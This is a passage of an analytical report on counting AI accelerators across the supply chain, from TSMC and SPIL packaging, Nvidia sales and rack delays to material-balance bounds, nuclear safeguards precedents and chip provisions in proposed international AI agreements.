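| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | Early construction | No date given |
| SPIL, Taiwan | Expanding existing capacity | Three times today's capacity by mid-2029 |

The last row reflects an agreement that Nvidia signed with SPIL in November 2026. SPIL announced on November 18 that the deal would pay for new lines and upgrades in Taiwan, according to UDN's *矽品攜手輝達簽數十億美元合作協議 先進封裝產能2029年中擴增至三倍*. Nvidia's newer agreement with Amkor, which Amkor valued at $1.3 billion, is for South Korea. Amkor did not specify whether the Korean lines will package complete accelerators. If they do, a Korean count would begin to include accelerators as well as memory.

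Most new packaging capacity will therefore be in Asia for several years. Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six overseas (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). Arizona's wafer output will meanwhile grow. TSMC's second Phoenix fab will make 3-nanometer chips, and the company has moved up the start of volume production there to the third quarter of 2027. If that date refers to wafer starts, the first wafers will come out around the end of that year, shortly before Amkor's plant is due to open. If the plant is delayed, those wafers would also go to Taiwan for packaging.

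When the Arizona packaging lines open, some Korean HBM will fly to Phoenix instead of Taiwan, and the United States will record memory imports in place of some wafer exports. Measured US accelerator output will rise from almost nothing to tens of thousands a month or more, even if the number of accelerators reaching American data centers does not change. The dies in those accelerators will also be included in US wafer output, so analysts will have to count at only one stage to avoid counting them twice.

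## From sold chip to running server with Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks

Wherever TSMC packages an accelerator, someone still has to build it into a server and install the server in a data center with enough power. Nvidia normally records the sale well before that, so its revenue includes accelerators that will not run for weeks or months. The wait was long for the first Blackwell racks, but Nvidia says it was much shorter for Vera Rubin.

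### When Nvidia records a sale

Nvidia records revenue from a product when it transfers control to the customer, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Payment is generally due shortly after delivery, whether or not the product is running. Nvidia does not normally accept returns, except from certain distributors, so a buyer whose data center is late keeps the chips.

Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud companies, AI laboratories and system integrators (companies that assemble complete installations for others). When a cloud company orders servers from Dell or Foxconn, Nvidia calls the cloud company an indirect customer and has to estimate its purchases.

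A server maker that buys directly from Nvidia still has to build, test and ship the server after Nvidia books the revenue. A cloud company that buys directly may have its servers ready sooner, but Nvidia says some direct customers also use outside integrators to finish the work. In SemiAnalysis's deliberately slow H100 example, four months passed between Nvidia's sale and the first rental.

Revenue by country is also a poor guide to where the chips are. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, which may differ from the shipping location. In the year to January 2026, $149.6 billion came from American customers, $42.3 billion from Taiwanese ones and $19.7 billion from customers based in China or Hong Kong. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese companies was for end customers in the United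 States and Europe, but did not give separate figures for the two.

The Chinese figure is even harder to convert into a number of accelerators. Licensed H20 sales made up almost none of the $19.7 billion, which may instead include H20s sold before the April 2025 controls, graphics cards, and equipment that Chinese companies installed abroad. Dividing the total by the price of an accelerator would therefore give a poor estimate of Chinese holdings.

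### The late Blackwell racks

Blackwell was already late before server makers had racks to build. On August 2, 2024, The Information reported that design flaws would delay the chip by at least a quarter. Later that month, Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield and would begin the production ramp in its fourth fiscal quarter, which started in late October. Nenni, an administrator of the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, reposted a commentary that quotes her and argues that the chip's logic was not at fault.

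SemiAnalysis attributed Blackwell's delay to its packaging. CoWoS-L connects Blackwell's two processor dies through small silicon bridges, which TSMC has to place very precisely. The dies, bridges, interposer and substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, which can warp the package. SemiAnalysis reported rumors that Nvidia was redesigning the bridges and the top few metal layers of the processor die, and called the redesign a primary cause of the delay. TSMC also had too little CoWoS-L capacity because it had mostly built capacity for the older variant, CoWoS-S.

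In the material balance, low yield is a loss because packages that warp never become accelerators, whereas a shortage of packaging slots only delays the dies waiting in the queue. Applying a normal yield to the early Blackwell wafers would therefore have permanently overstated the number of accelerators, while ignoring the queue would only have dated them too early. If the rumor about the top metal layers was right, TSMC could still have used new masks on wafers that had not reached those layers, which would have limited the loss.

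3D InCites relayed reports that Google had already ordered more than 400,000 GB200 chips for over $10 billion, and that Microsoft's plan to have GB200s ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025 was in doubt. The GB200 is a module with one Grace processor and two Blackwell accelerators. DIGITIMES put its price at up to $70,000, so 400,000 modules could have cost as much as $28 billion. Google's reported order was probably for 400,000 accelerators, or 200,000 modules. It is often unclear from press reports whether a figure counts modules or accelerators, and misreading it can double or halve an estimate.

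Nvidia's main product for these chips was the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 accelerators to work as one machine. Jensen Huang later said the company had to reinvent its whole supply chain to build the first generation. In late 2024 the press reported that racks were overheating and that suppliers had to redesign them repeatedly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat*, Nvidia told Reuters such changes were a normal part of development.

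Analysts disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Tom's Hardware, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Business Insider that suppliers had mostly fixed the cooling and that the reports were overblown. TrendForce expected Blackwell shipments to peak only in mid-2025, nearly half a year late. Tom's Hardware first attributed this forecast to overheating in *Nvidia may postpone volume ramp-up of Blackwell machines* (2024), then corrected the article because TrendForce had cited high power consumption and the connections between chips. Patel could therefore have been right about the cooling even though the racks were late.

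The racks were late. Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said at the 2025 Computex trade show that GB200 rack shipments had begun at the end of the first quarter. *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that Foxconn, Inventec, Dell and Wistron had solved problems including leaks in the liquid cooling, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Nvidia began shipping the GB300, the GB200's successor, in the quarter to July 2025. Rack production had thus recovered by about mid-2025, roughly when TrendForce expected.

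These reports do not give the number of accelerators waiting, but sales estimates indicate the rough scale. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 201,000 B200s in the last quarter of 2024, while the investment bank Raymond James had cut its Blackwell forecast for that quarter to 100,000. These figures correspond to between 1,400 and 2,800 GB200 racks if all the accelerators were meant for such racks. An accelerator sold in mid-November would have waited at least four and a half months for its rack to ship.

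The true backlog from that quarter was smaller, because Nvidia also sold Blackwells for ordinary eight-accelerator servers, which did not need the new rack. Accelerators sold between January and March 2025 would have added to the backlog. When server makers cleared it, data centers could install accelerators that TSMC had packaged in 2024, so installations in mid-2025 could exceed production in the same period.

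### What server makers' inventories can show

Accelerators waiting for assembly should appear in the inventories of server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro. All four publish total inventory, but not how many accelerators they hold. Foxconn also assembles iPhones, Quanta makes laptops, and Dell sells PCs, so their totals include stock for those products. A rise in inventory at Supermicro, which mostly makes servers, is easier to interpret, though its total also includes processors, ordinary memory and finished machines.

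A large rack backlog would still be visible in a server maker's inventory. DIGITIMES put the price of a complete GB200 rack at more than $3 million. At that price, 1,000 finished racks, which hold 72,000 accelerators, would be worth about $3 billion, though a server maker carries them at its own cost, which is somewhat lower. If inventory rose by several billion dollars in one quarter and sales then jumped, that would fit a backlog that formed and cleared, but a company buying parts for a larger order would show the same pattern.

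A server maker's accounts also can't be used to set an upper limit on the accelerators in its buildings. If a cloud company buys accelerators from Nvidia and hands them to Foxconn to assemble into servers, Foxconn may never own them. The chips would then be in Foxconn's factory but on the cloud company's balance sheet, possibly as equipment instead of inventory.

Nvidia's revenue from Taiwanese customers, $42.3 billion in the year to January 2026, gives a rough estimate of how many accelerators server makers hold. It averages $3.5 billion a month, so by Little's law server makers hold about $3.5 billion of goods for each month that assembly takes. At $35,000 an accelerator, that is about 100,000 accelerators. The estimate is too high to the extent that the revenue includes networking equipment and graphics cards, and too low to the extent that American customers have servers assembled in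 Taiwan.

### Vera Rubin's first quarter

Vera Rubin racks reached customers with less trouble than Blackwell racks. Nvidia began production shipments in August 2026, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), and the platform brought in nearly $20 billion by October 25. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Nvidia, its largest cloud customers put Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time Grace Blackwell took.

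This is Nvidia's claim, and the company benefits if investors believe it. "Into production" presumably means that customers' work was running on the racks, but Nvidia did not define the term or say when the month began. If it began when a rack arrived at the data center, the month excludes assembly, which caused much of the Blackwell delay. The claim also covers only the largest cloud companies, which have more engineers and prepared buildings than most buyers.

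Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported in November that Rubin racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, so at least some racks went from shipment to operation in less than four months. This outside evidence is consistent with a one-month lag, but also with a lag of two or three months.

A shorter lag is plausible for Vera Rubin because server makers had done much of this work before. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe the new rack as the second generation of Oberon, the design Nvidia introduced with Grace Blackwell. The new rack's compute trays, the drawers that hold the accelerators, have no internal cables, so workers have fewer connections to make and test.

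Even a one-month lag leaves many accelerators idle during a steep ramp. Nvidia has not said how many Rubins it sold, but its August call allows a rough estimate. Nvidia expects about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt of Rubin data center, and says a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million accelerators, or about 350,000 per gigawatt. Revenue of $20 billion would then correspond to half a gigawatt, or about 175,000 accelerators. The implied price of $113,000 each includes processors, networking and other equipment. If early buyers took less of that equipment and paid $80,000 per accelerator, the number would be 250,000.

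Suppose that sales rose steadily from zero at the start of August to October 25, a period of 84 days. With a lag of *d* days between sale and operation, the share of accelerators running at the end would be

running share = ((84 − *d*) ÷ 84)²

The square arises because weekly sales grow in a straight line, so cumulative sales grow with the square of time.

| Lag from sale to operation | Share running on October 25 | Running, of 175,000 sold | Sold but not yet running |
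|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 41% | 72,000 | 103,000 |
| 61 days | 7% | 13,000 | 162,000 |

On these assumptions, fewer than half of the Rubins that Nvidia had sold were running when the quarter ended, even if the one-month claim covers the whole time from sale to operation. With steady sales, a one-month lag would leave only a third of a quarter's sales not yet running.

### Delivered chips without power

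Late in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a different reason for idle chips. He said on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman that the main problem was power and the speed of building near it, and that a company without enough power or fast enough construction could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". In the fuller quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025), he adds that this "is my problem today" and that he lacks warm shells, meaning buildings ready for servers.

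TechRadar reported that Nadella said Microsoft had such chips. His first sentence was hypothetical, but the next makes that reading reasonable. He gave no number and did not say whether the chips were in a warehouse, at a server maker or already in data-center racks. His statement is good evidence that the problem existed at one of Nvidia's largest customers, since he had little reason to invent it, but it isn't specific enough for an analyst to subtract those chips from a count.

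The number could be large, because one late building can hold up many accelerators. Nvidia puts its Blackwell revenue at $25 billion per gigawatt. At $3 million a rack, a delayed 100-megawatt site would hold up to about 830 racks, or 60,000 accelerators. The true number would be lower because part of that revenue comes from networking between racks.

Buyers can limit the problem by ordering later. Wccftech reported that Nadella did not want to buy too much of one Nvidia generation. Nvidia releases a new generation each year, so a company that expects its building to be ready in a year has good reason to wait for a newer chip.

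The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In August, Kress said that Nvidia's compute was "fully utilized" in every cloud it serves, but this doesn't cover undelivered or unpowered chips, which are not yet part of a cloud. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the main constraints, including power, buildings, memory and wafers, he said the entire supply chain was challenged. He had said earlier on the call that customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

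Rental prices are also inconclusive. According to Observer, Kress said that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's introduction, and that some customers renewing Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. High rents make it expensive to leave a chip idle, so owners will plug in whatever they can. But a shortage of powered buildings would also raise rents by limiting the number of chips available to rent.

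Nvidia's annual report warns that shortages of data centers, energy or capital could delay customers' deployments. By October 2026, Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, the specialist AI cloud companies, that depend on those companies securing financing and getting their equipment running. It had also signed $74 billion of leases that had not yet started.

Comparing sales with new capacity gives a partial test for the neoclouds. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. Its data-center sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies, a group that includes the neoclouds, were about $32 billion in the quarter to April, $40 billion in the quarter to July and $47.5 billion in the quarter to October. If sales in the last quarter of the fiscal year only match those of the October quarter, the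 year's total will be $167 billion, or 6.7 gigawatts at the Blackwell rate.

That is 1.7 gigawatts more than the neoclouds were due to add. Businesses and governments that run their own servers, along with racks on their way to customers, would account for part of the difference, so the figures don't suggest a very large backlog. But several hundred megawatts of equipment could easily be idle without showing up in these figures. The 8 gigawatts is also Nvidia's forecast, and it may include sites with racks in place but no power.

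Putting new equipment into use depends heavily on new buildings opening on time. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $20 billion of Rubin equipment and $87.6 billion of other data-center products. By the same conversion, at $40 billion per gigawatt for Rubin and $25 billion for the rest, this equipment would need about 4 gigawatts. If customers brought only 3.6 gigawatts into service for it, about $10 billion of it would sit idle. At 2026 sales rates, a shortfall too small to notice in construction statistics could leave hundreds of thousands of accelerators unused.

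### Which accelerators belong in national holdings

Neither a sale nor a plan to buy adds to national holdings by itself. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million Nvidia accelerators by mid-2028, but TSMC had yet to package most of them.

| State | What has happened | Useful evidence | Counts toward the buyer's country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | Nvidia has transferred control | Nvidia's revenue | Only if the accelerator is already there |
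| Delivered | The accelerator has arrived in the country | Import records, buyers' statements | Yes |
| Installed | The rack is in place in a data center | Buyers' reports of installed capacity | Yes |
| Running | The rack has power and is doing work | Cloud services, rental listings, electricity use | Yes, and it adds to usable computing power |

Delivered accelerators without power belong in the count because their owners can use them as soon as a building is ready, move them to another site in the same country, or sell them. In this respect they are closer to running chips than to dies in a bank, which still need memory and packaging.

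Counting unpowered chips overstates what a country can do with its accelerators today, so an estimate of American companies' computing power this quarter should leave out Microsoft's idle chips. Export-control officials and inspectors should count them, because the owner could start using them without any further import. Estimates should therefore give delivered and running accelerators as separate figures.

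Accelerators in a Taiwanese server factory count as Taiwanese holdings by location, even if Microsoft has paid for them. But they leave within weeks or months, and Taiwan's companies can't normally use them in the meantime. They are best listed separately as goods in transit, like the H200s in Hong Kong, and added to American holdings only when the racks arrive.

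## Bounding a country's new accelerators when the stocks are unknown

An analyst may know how many wafers, memory stacks or packaging slots went into accelerators without knowing how many parts were in storage. That is not enough to calculate deliveries, but it is enough to set limits on them. The material balance can be written as

deliveries = inputs − losses − (closing stock − opening stock)

Call inputs net of losses N, and suppose that neither stock can be smaller than zero or larger than some amount S. Deliveries are highest if the stock was full at the start and empty at the end, and lowest if it went from empty to full. So

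N − S ≤ deliveries ≤ N + S

The stock S covers everything between the point where the analyst counts inputs and the point where the accelerator arrives. If the analyst counts wafer starts, S includes wafers in the fab, die banks, packages on the line, unsold accelerators and racks in transit. If the analyst counts packages instead, S is smaller because it excludes wafers in the fab and die banks.

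### Longer windows help only when production is steady

Suppose a line completes 100,000 accelerators a month, each takes six months, and the analyst knows only that the stock can't exceed six months' output. By Little's law, S is then 600,000.

| Window | True deliveries | Lower limit | Upper limit | Error each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 300,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 200% |
| One year | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 50% |
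| Five years | 6 million | 5.4 million | 6.6 million | 10% |

For the quarter, the formula gives a lower limit of −300,000, which the table replaces with zero. S is 600,000 accelerators in every row, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. If parts going into storage make the estimate for one quarter too high, the estimate for a later quarter will be too low when they come out. Adding up the error limits for 20 separate quarters would give 12 million, twenty times the true limit for five years.

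Knowing how long production takes narrows the limits. A running line's stock is at least its shortest cycle time multiplied by its output rate. If a B300 takes 17 to 31 weeks to make and nothing waits in storage, the stock at each date is between 17 and 31 weeks' output. The error for a year is then at most 14 weeks' output, or 27% of the year's total. The 17-week minimum is a physical limit, but the 31-week maximum is a judgment, and a large die bank would make it too low. A window that begins before a product's first wafer start also helps, because the opening stock is then zero and deliveries can't exceed N.

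The improvement with longer windows disappears when production grows exponentially. If input grows at rate g, cumulative input up to time t is I(t) ÷ g. With a constant lag L, cumulative output is I(t − L) ÷ g, so

cumulative output = e^(−gL) × cumulative input

The ratio of cumulative output to cumulative input is the same as the ratio for a single quarter or year. If input grows 1.7-fold a year, about the growth of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and the lag is six months, the ratio is 1 ÷ √1.7, or 77%. The other 23% of everything ever started is still in the pipeline, and that share doesn't shrink over time because the pipeline grows as fast as the total.

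An analyst who knows the growth rate can correct for this by multiplying inputs by 0.77. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about the lag. The multiplier is 0.80 for a five-month lag and 0.70 for an eight-month lag, a range less than half the size of the 23% gap.

The gap is larger in computing power than in number of chips, because newer accelerators are faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the computing power of chips entering production grew at the same rate, then with a six-month lag only 55% of the computing power started to date would be complete. If all wafer starts stopped on one day, the number of accelerators ever made would still rise by 30% over the next six months, and their total computing power by 82%.

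### A balance for Nvidia in 2025

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough balance for its fiscal year from late January 2025 to late January 2026. Sales to customers based in the United States, Taiwan, and China (including Hong Kong) were about $212 billion. Inventory rose from $10.1 billion to $21.4 billion, and the closing total included $8.8 billion each of work in process and finished goods. Converting these dollar amounts into numbers of accelerators requires seven assumptions.

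| | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerators made up 75% of revenue and of each inventory line | Middle of Epoch AI's 70–80% range |
| B | The average accelerator sold for $33,000 | Low end of the B200's estimated price, since Hoppers cost less |
| C | Opening inventory was a third raw materials, a third work in process and a third finished goods | Chosen for simplicity |
| D | In January 2025 a finished accelerator cost $4,500 and the dies for one cost $600 | Between the costs of an H200 and a B200 |
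| E | 70% of unfinished units had entered packaging, at both dates | Epoch AI's central figure |
| F | Closing finished goods included 700,000 H200s at $3,480 each, and the accelerators in the rest were Blackwells at $7,450 | Reuters' count and Epoch AI's costs |
| G | Nvidia wrote down 650,000 H20s, sold 70,000 of them and scrapped none | Middle of Epoch AI's range, and Nvidia's reported sales |

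Assumptions A and B give sales of 4.8 million accelerators. Jensen Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwells by October 2025 allows a partial check. Subtracting the roughly 200,000 that date from 2024 leaves 2.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia also sold about 330,000 H200s and 350,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025. Adding these and 1.5 million for the last fiscal quarter, calculated from revenue in the same way, gives about 5 million, 4% above the 4.8 million. This total excludes Hoppers sold between April and October.

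The stocks below are in millions of accelerators. They exclude raw materials, which are mostly memory, because the balance counts dies.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators in inventory | 0.56 | 1.34 |
| Unfinished accelerators, including loose dies | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| H20s written down but not sold | – | 0.58 |
| Total | 1.32 | 3.07 |

The stock therefore rose by 1.75 million. Adding this to sales implies that Nvidia received good dies for about 6.6 million accelerators, net of packaging losses. It sold 73% of that number, so treating the dies as sales would have overstated sales by 36%. H200s and H20s held up by export controls made up 1.28 million of the closing stock. Without them, the stock would have grown only from 1.3 million to 1.8 million.

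Suppose an analyst knew the 6.6 million but had no inventory figures, and set S at six months of average sales, or 2.4 million. The limits would be 4.2 million and 9.0 million, which include the 4.8 million. That would be partly luck, because the closing stock was 3.1 million, well above S. The limits held because the opening stock offset part of the closing stock. The cycle time is a poor guide to the largest possible stock in a year when export controls can strand a million finished chips.

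An error that affects both the opening and closing stocks mostly cancels out. Replacing the 70% in assumption E with the 50% from Epoch AI's earlier analysis adds 350,000 units to the closing stock and 230,000 to the opening one, so the rise changes by only 120,000. The assumed price has a larger effect, since sales would be 5.3 million at $30,000 an accelerator and 4.4 million at $36,000.

These are Nvidia's sales, and the accelerators still had to reach data centers. Nvidia sold roughly 400,000 a month at the start of the period and 500,000 a month at the end. If each took two months to arrive, the stock in transit and at server makers rose from 800,000 to 1 million, and deliveries were 4.6 million. If the delay at the start and the delay at the end could each independently have been anywhere from zero to four months, deliveries were between 2.8 million and 6.4 million.

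Estimating one country's new accelerators also requires its share of the total. If the United States received 55 to 75% of the 4.6 million, it gained 2.5 to 3.5 million. That share is a guess, because Nvidia's revenue by country doesn't show where accelerators go. Narrowing the range would take better data on both destinations and stocks.

### How nuclear inspectors handle unknown stocks

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They rely on the same balance. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the IAEA's equation:

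MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the additions, Y is the removals, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the book inventory and PE.

Nuclear operators therefore divide a site into areas, take a full physical inventory of each area at fixed dates, and use each closing count as the next opening count. For accelerators, counting stocks on one agreed day would avoid the double counting that arises when companies close their books in different months.

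The Department of Energy distinguishes between areas that hold separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, and areas that handle material in bulk, such as powder or liquid. In an item area, MUF should be zero, and any other result means something is wrong. In a bulk area, some MUF is normal because measurements are never exact.

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, had a problem of the second kind. The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation built it to make mixed plutonium and uranium fuel for two fast reactors, according to *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility*. From 1986 the corporation worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on automated instruments for measuring the plutonium.

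In May 1994 Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which the plant processed powder. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for* (1994) calls the site a reprocessing plant, but the fuel production line it describes matches the fuel facility. The operator had expected 1.5 kilograms to collect in each box, or 25.5 in all. Three boxes held a total of 43 kilograms, while the other 14 averaged 1.9, not far above the forecast.

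Japanese officials said they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified it in April. They also admitted that they had known about the build-up since 1988 but hadn't recorded the discrepancy until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, raised it. *Japan's missing plutonium*, in the Independent, reported that the amount was enough for nine bombs and that the institute wanted the plant closed.

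The officials put their measurement error at 10%, and some engineers thought it could be 15%, which on 70 kilograms is 7 to 10.5 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, according to CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*. So even if the inspectors knew exactly which boxes held the plutonium, they might be unable to rule out that enough for a bomb was missing.

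An inspector can count tested dies and finished accelerators, so a packaging plant should be able to account for every accelerator after final test. Before then, uncertainty about yield has the same effect as measurement error. At CoWoS yields of 95 to 99%, a plant packaging 1 million accelerators might lose 10,000 or 50,000, so a false yield figure could hide up to 40,000 good ones. The uncertainty is much larger at wafer test, where 50 to 85% of dies may pass. An inspector could limit the problem by counting dies after the test and keeping the rejects.

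MUF also works only if all four terms are measured separately, because deriving one from the others makes the answer zero by construction. The Nvidia balance has this weakness, since the figure of 6.6 million sets of dies was calculated from sales and the change in stock. Testing the balance would require an independent count, such as TSMC's record of the wafers it shipped to Nvidia.

### What proposed AI agreements say about unfinished chips

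Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of dangerous AI by controlling accelerators. Most of the proposals cover chip production but include little about parts that already exist when an agreement begins.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), is the most detailed proposal. It would require the United States, China and other parties to put every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Each party would submit a register of those chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Nvidia's written-down H20s would therefore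 stay in the count if they were in a large enough group.

Under a separate article on production, monitoring would begin at fabrication, cover HBM, processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly, and continue until the chips were installed in a declared facility. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

That covers a die from the day monitoring starts, but it's less clear what happens to dies already in a bank. The register lists AI chips in clusters, and a die without memory or packaging can't compute. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definitions to an annex they have not drafted. The 120 days are also slightly longer than 17 weeks, the shortest estimate for making a B300 from wafer start, so dies banked when the agreement took effect could all be finished accelerators before the first register was due.

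The notes in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, written for a version of the same treaty, recommend first monitoring HBM production, die fabrication, and the later steps through server assembly. They argue that inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication. Inspectors can check for HBM only after packaging, and that check would miss accelerators like Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses slower memory. They could check the circuits on a bare die if they could see the design.

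*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include tracking of chip production, three include inspections of fabs, and two include limits on how many chips anyone may make. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the hardware problem into keeping monitored chips under control, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They argue that if tracking new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

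Production tracking misses a banked die because TSMC finished it before the agreement began, and a search for existing chips misses it because it isn't yet a chip in a data center. Existing chips are already hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Nvidia's stock of about 3.1 million unfinished, unsold and written-down accelerators in January 2026 is nearly as large as that last group, and is probably not included in the total, since Epoch counts chips that designers have sold.

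Two other papers describe tools that could cover unfinished parts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors of chip plants examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check for required security features. The same access would let them count chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical rule that advanced AI chips may be only in production plants, data centers, storage sites, disposal sites, or, for a limited time, in transit, with each location declared. The rule would also apply to die banks if it covered dies as well as chips.

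*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction and compares it to nuclear material accounting. It notes that fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometers as of 2023, which makes a registry easier to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise argues for keeping the supply chain concentrated because inspectors would have fewer plants to watch.

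### How fast a die bank could become accelerators

For a B300, the number of accelerators that someone could finish within T weeks is the smallest of three quantities:

dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, and packaging capacity per week × (T − 8)

The 8 is Epoch AI's estimate, in weeks, of the time needed for packaging, final assembly and test. The table assumes a bank of 1 million dies, enough for 500,000 accelerators, with all the memory in stock. It uses TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 and assumes 15 accelerators per wafer, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia.

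| Packaging capacity available | Time to start all the packages | Time until the last accelerator is finished |
|---|---|---|
| All of TSMC's (70,000 wafers a month) | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| A tenth of TSMC's | 21 weeks | 29 weeks |
| A small hidden line (1,000 wafers a month) | 33 months | Almost 3 years |

An existing packaging plant could turn a large die bank into accelerators in under three months, with the first ready in eight weeks. Building and installing the racks would add a month or more. A secret packaging line would take much longer unless it was large, and a large line would be hard to hide.

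Memory changes the answer more than packaging does. Half a million B300s need 4 million HBM stacks, and making new stacks takes over two quarters. A country that held the dies but not the memory would need at least that long to use them, and longer if it had no access to an HBM plant. Counting only dies or only memory could therefore overstate the threat. Inspectors would need to count both and work out how many complete sets they make, allowing for designs that use a different memory.

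The speed affects how much warning other countries would get. Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time, the time a country would need to build dangerous AI after deciding to break the agreement. They acknowledge that breakout time is short if existing chips are allowed to remain, and that it might be a decade or more if the chips and the supply chain were gone. A die bank with matching memory would put breakout time much closer to the short end, because fabrication, the slow part, is already complete.

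### A cut-off date, declared stocks or counts at the packaging plant

An agreement could deal with unfinished parts in three ways, and they work best together.

An agreement with a cut-off date could permit accelerators from wafers started before that date, only those already packaged, or only those already delivered. The wafer-start limit is the most generous. At 2025's growth rate and with a six-month lag, it would allow about 30% more accelerators than had ever been made by the cut-off. A limit at packaging would allow fewer but would leave die banks that someone would have to guard or destroy. Announcing any cut-off in advance invites a rush, like the Chinese purchases of Samsung's HBM in December 2024. Setting the cut-off on or before the day of the announcement would remove the incentive to rush.

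Each company would declare how many wafers, good dies, HBM stacks and finished accelerators it held on the same day, and where. This supplies the opening stock that the balance needs. Inspectors could check the figures without counting everything. TSMC's record of wafers shipped should match Nvidia's record of wafers received. A company that runs a large line but declares almost no work in process must be wrong, since work in process is at least the output rate multiplied by the minimum cycle time. If a company hides dies and packages them later at a monitored plant, the plant will produce more accelerators than its declared dies could make, and MUF will be negative.

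Counting at the packaging plants would be the most direct method. Every accelerator has to pass through one, so a count of finished packages gives the number of new accelerators without estimating the stocks upstream. S would then cover only unsold accelerators and goods on their way to buyers. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a precedent in arms control, in which American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

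The count would miss accelerators from undeclared plants and those finished before the inspectors arrived. Counting would also become harder as packaging spreads to more companies and sites. The Foundry Rule already makes foundries check their customers, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains, and a similar duty on packaging companies would give inspectors a second record to check their count against.

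How accurate the count must be depends on the agreement's terms. If the agreement only freezes production, missing 5% of the world's accelerators leaves a 5% error. If it requires a country to destroy 90% of its stock and the count misses an amount equal to 5% of that stock, the country keeps about 15% instead of 10%, which is 50% more than intended. Even a modest die bank would therefore matter under an agreement that requires deep cuts.

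### Objections on secrecy and cost

Chip companies guard the figures that a declaration would contain. Competitors could work out the yield from the number of dies entering packaging and the number of accelerators leaving it, and yield affects prices and shows how well a process works. Stocks by product would show which chip was about to launch or was selling badly. Governments would worry that an enemy could use a list of storage sites to choose targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the tradeoff between transparency and security as one of the main difficulties, and Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among their proposal's costs.

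Inspectors don't need every figure. They could count output at the exit of a packaging plant without learning the yield of any step, and declarations could combine products into one total of complete sets. Nvidia already publishes the value of its inventory in three categories every quarter. For locations, Scher and colleagues point to the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union used a classified agreement to tell each other where their strategic weapons were. These measures reduce the confidentiality problem but don't remove it, because inspectors who suspected a false declaration would still want the yield data.

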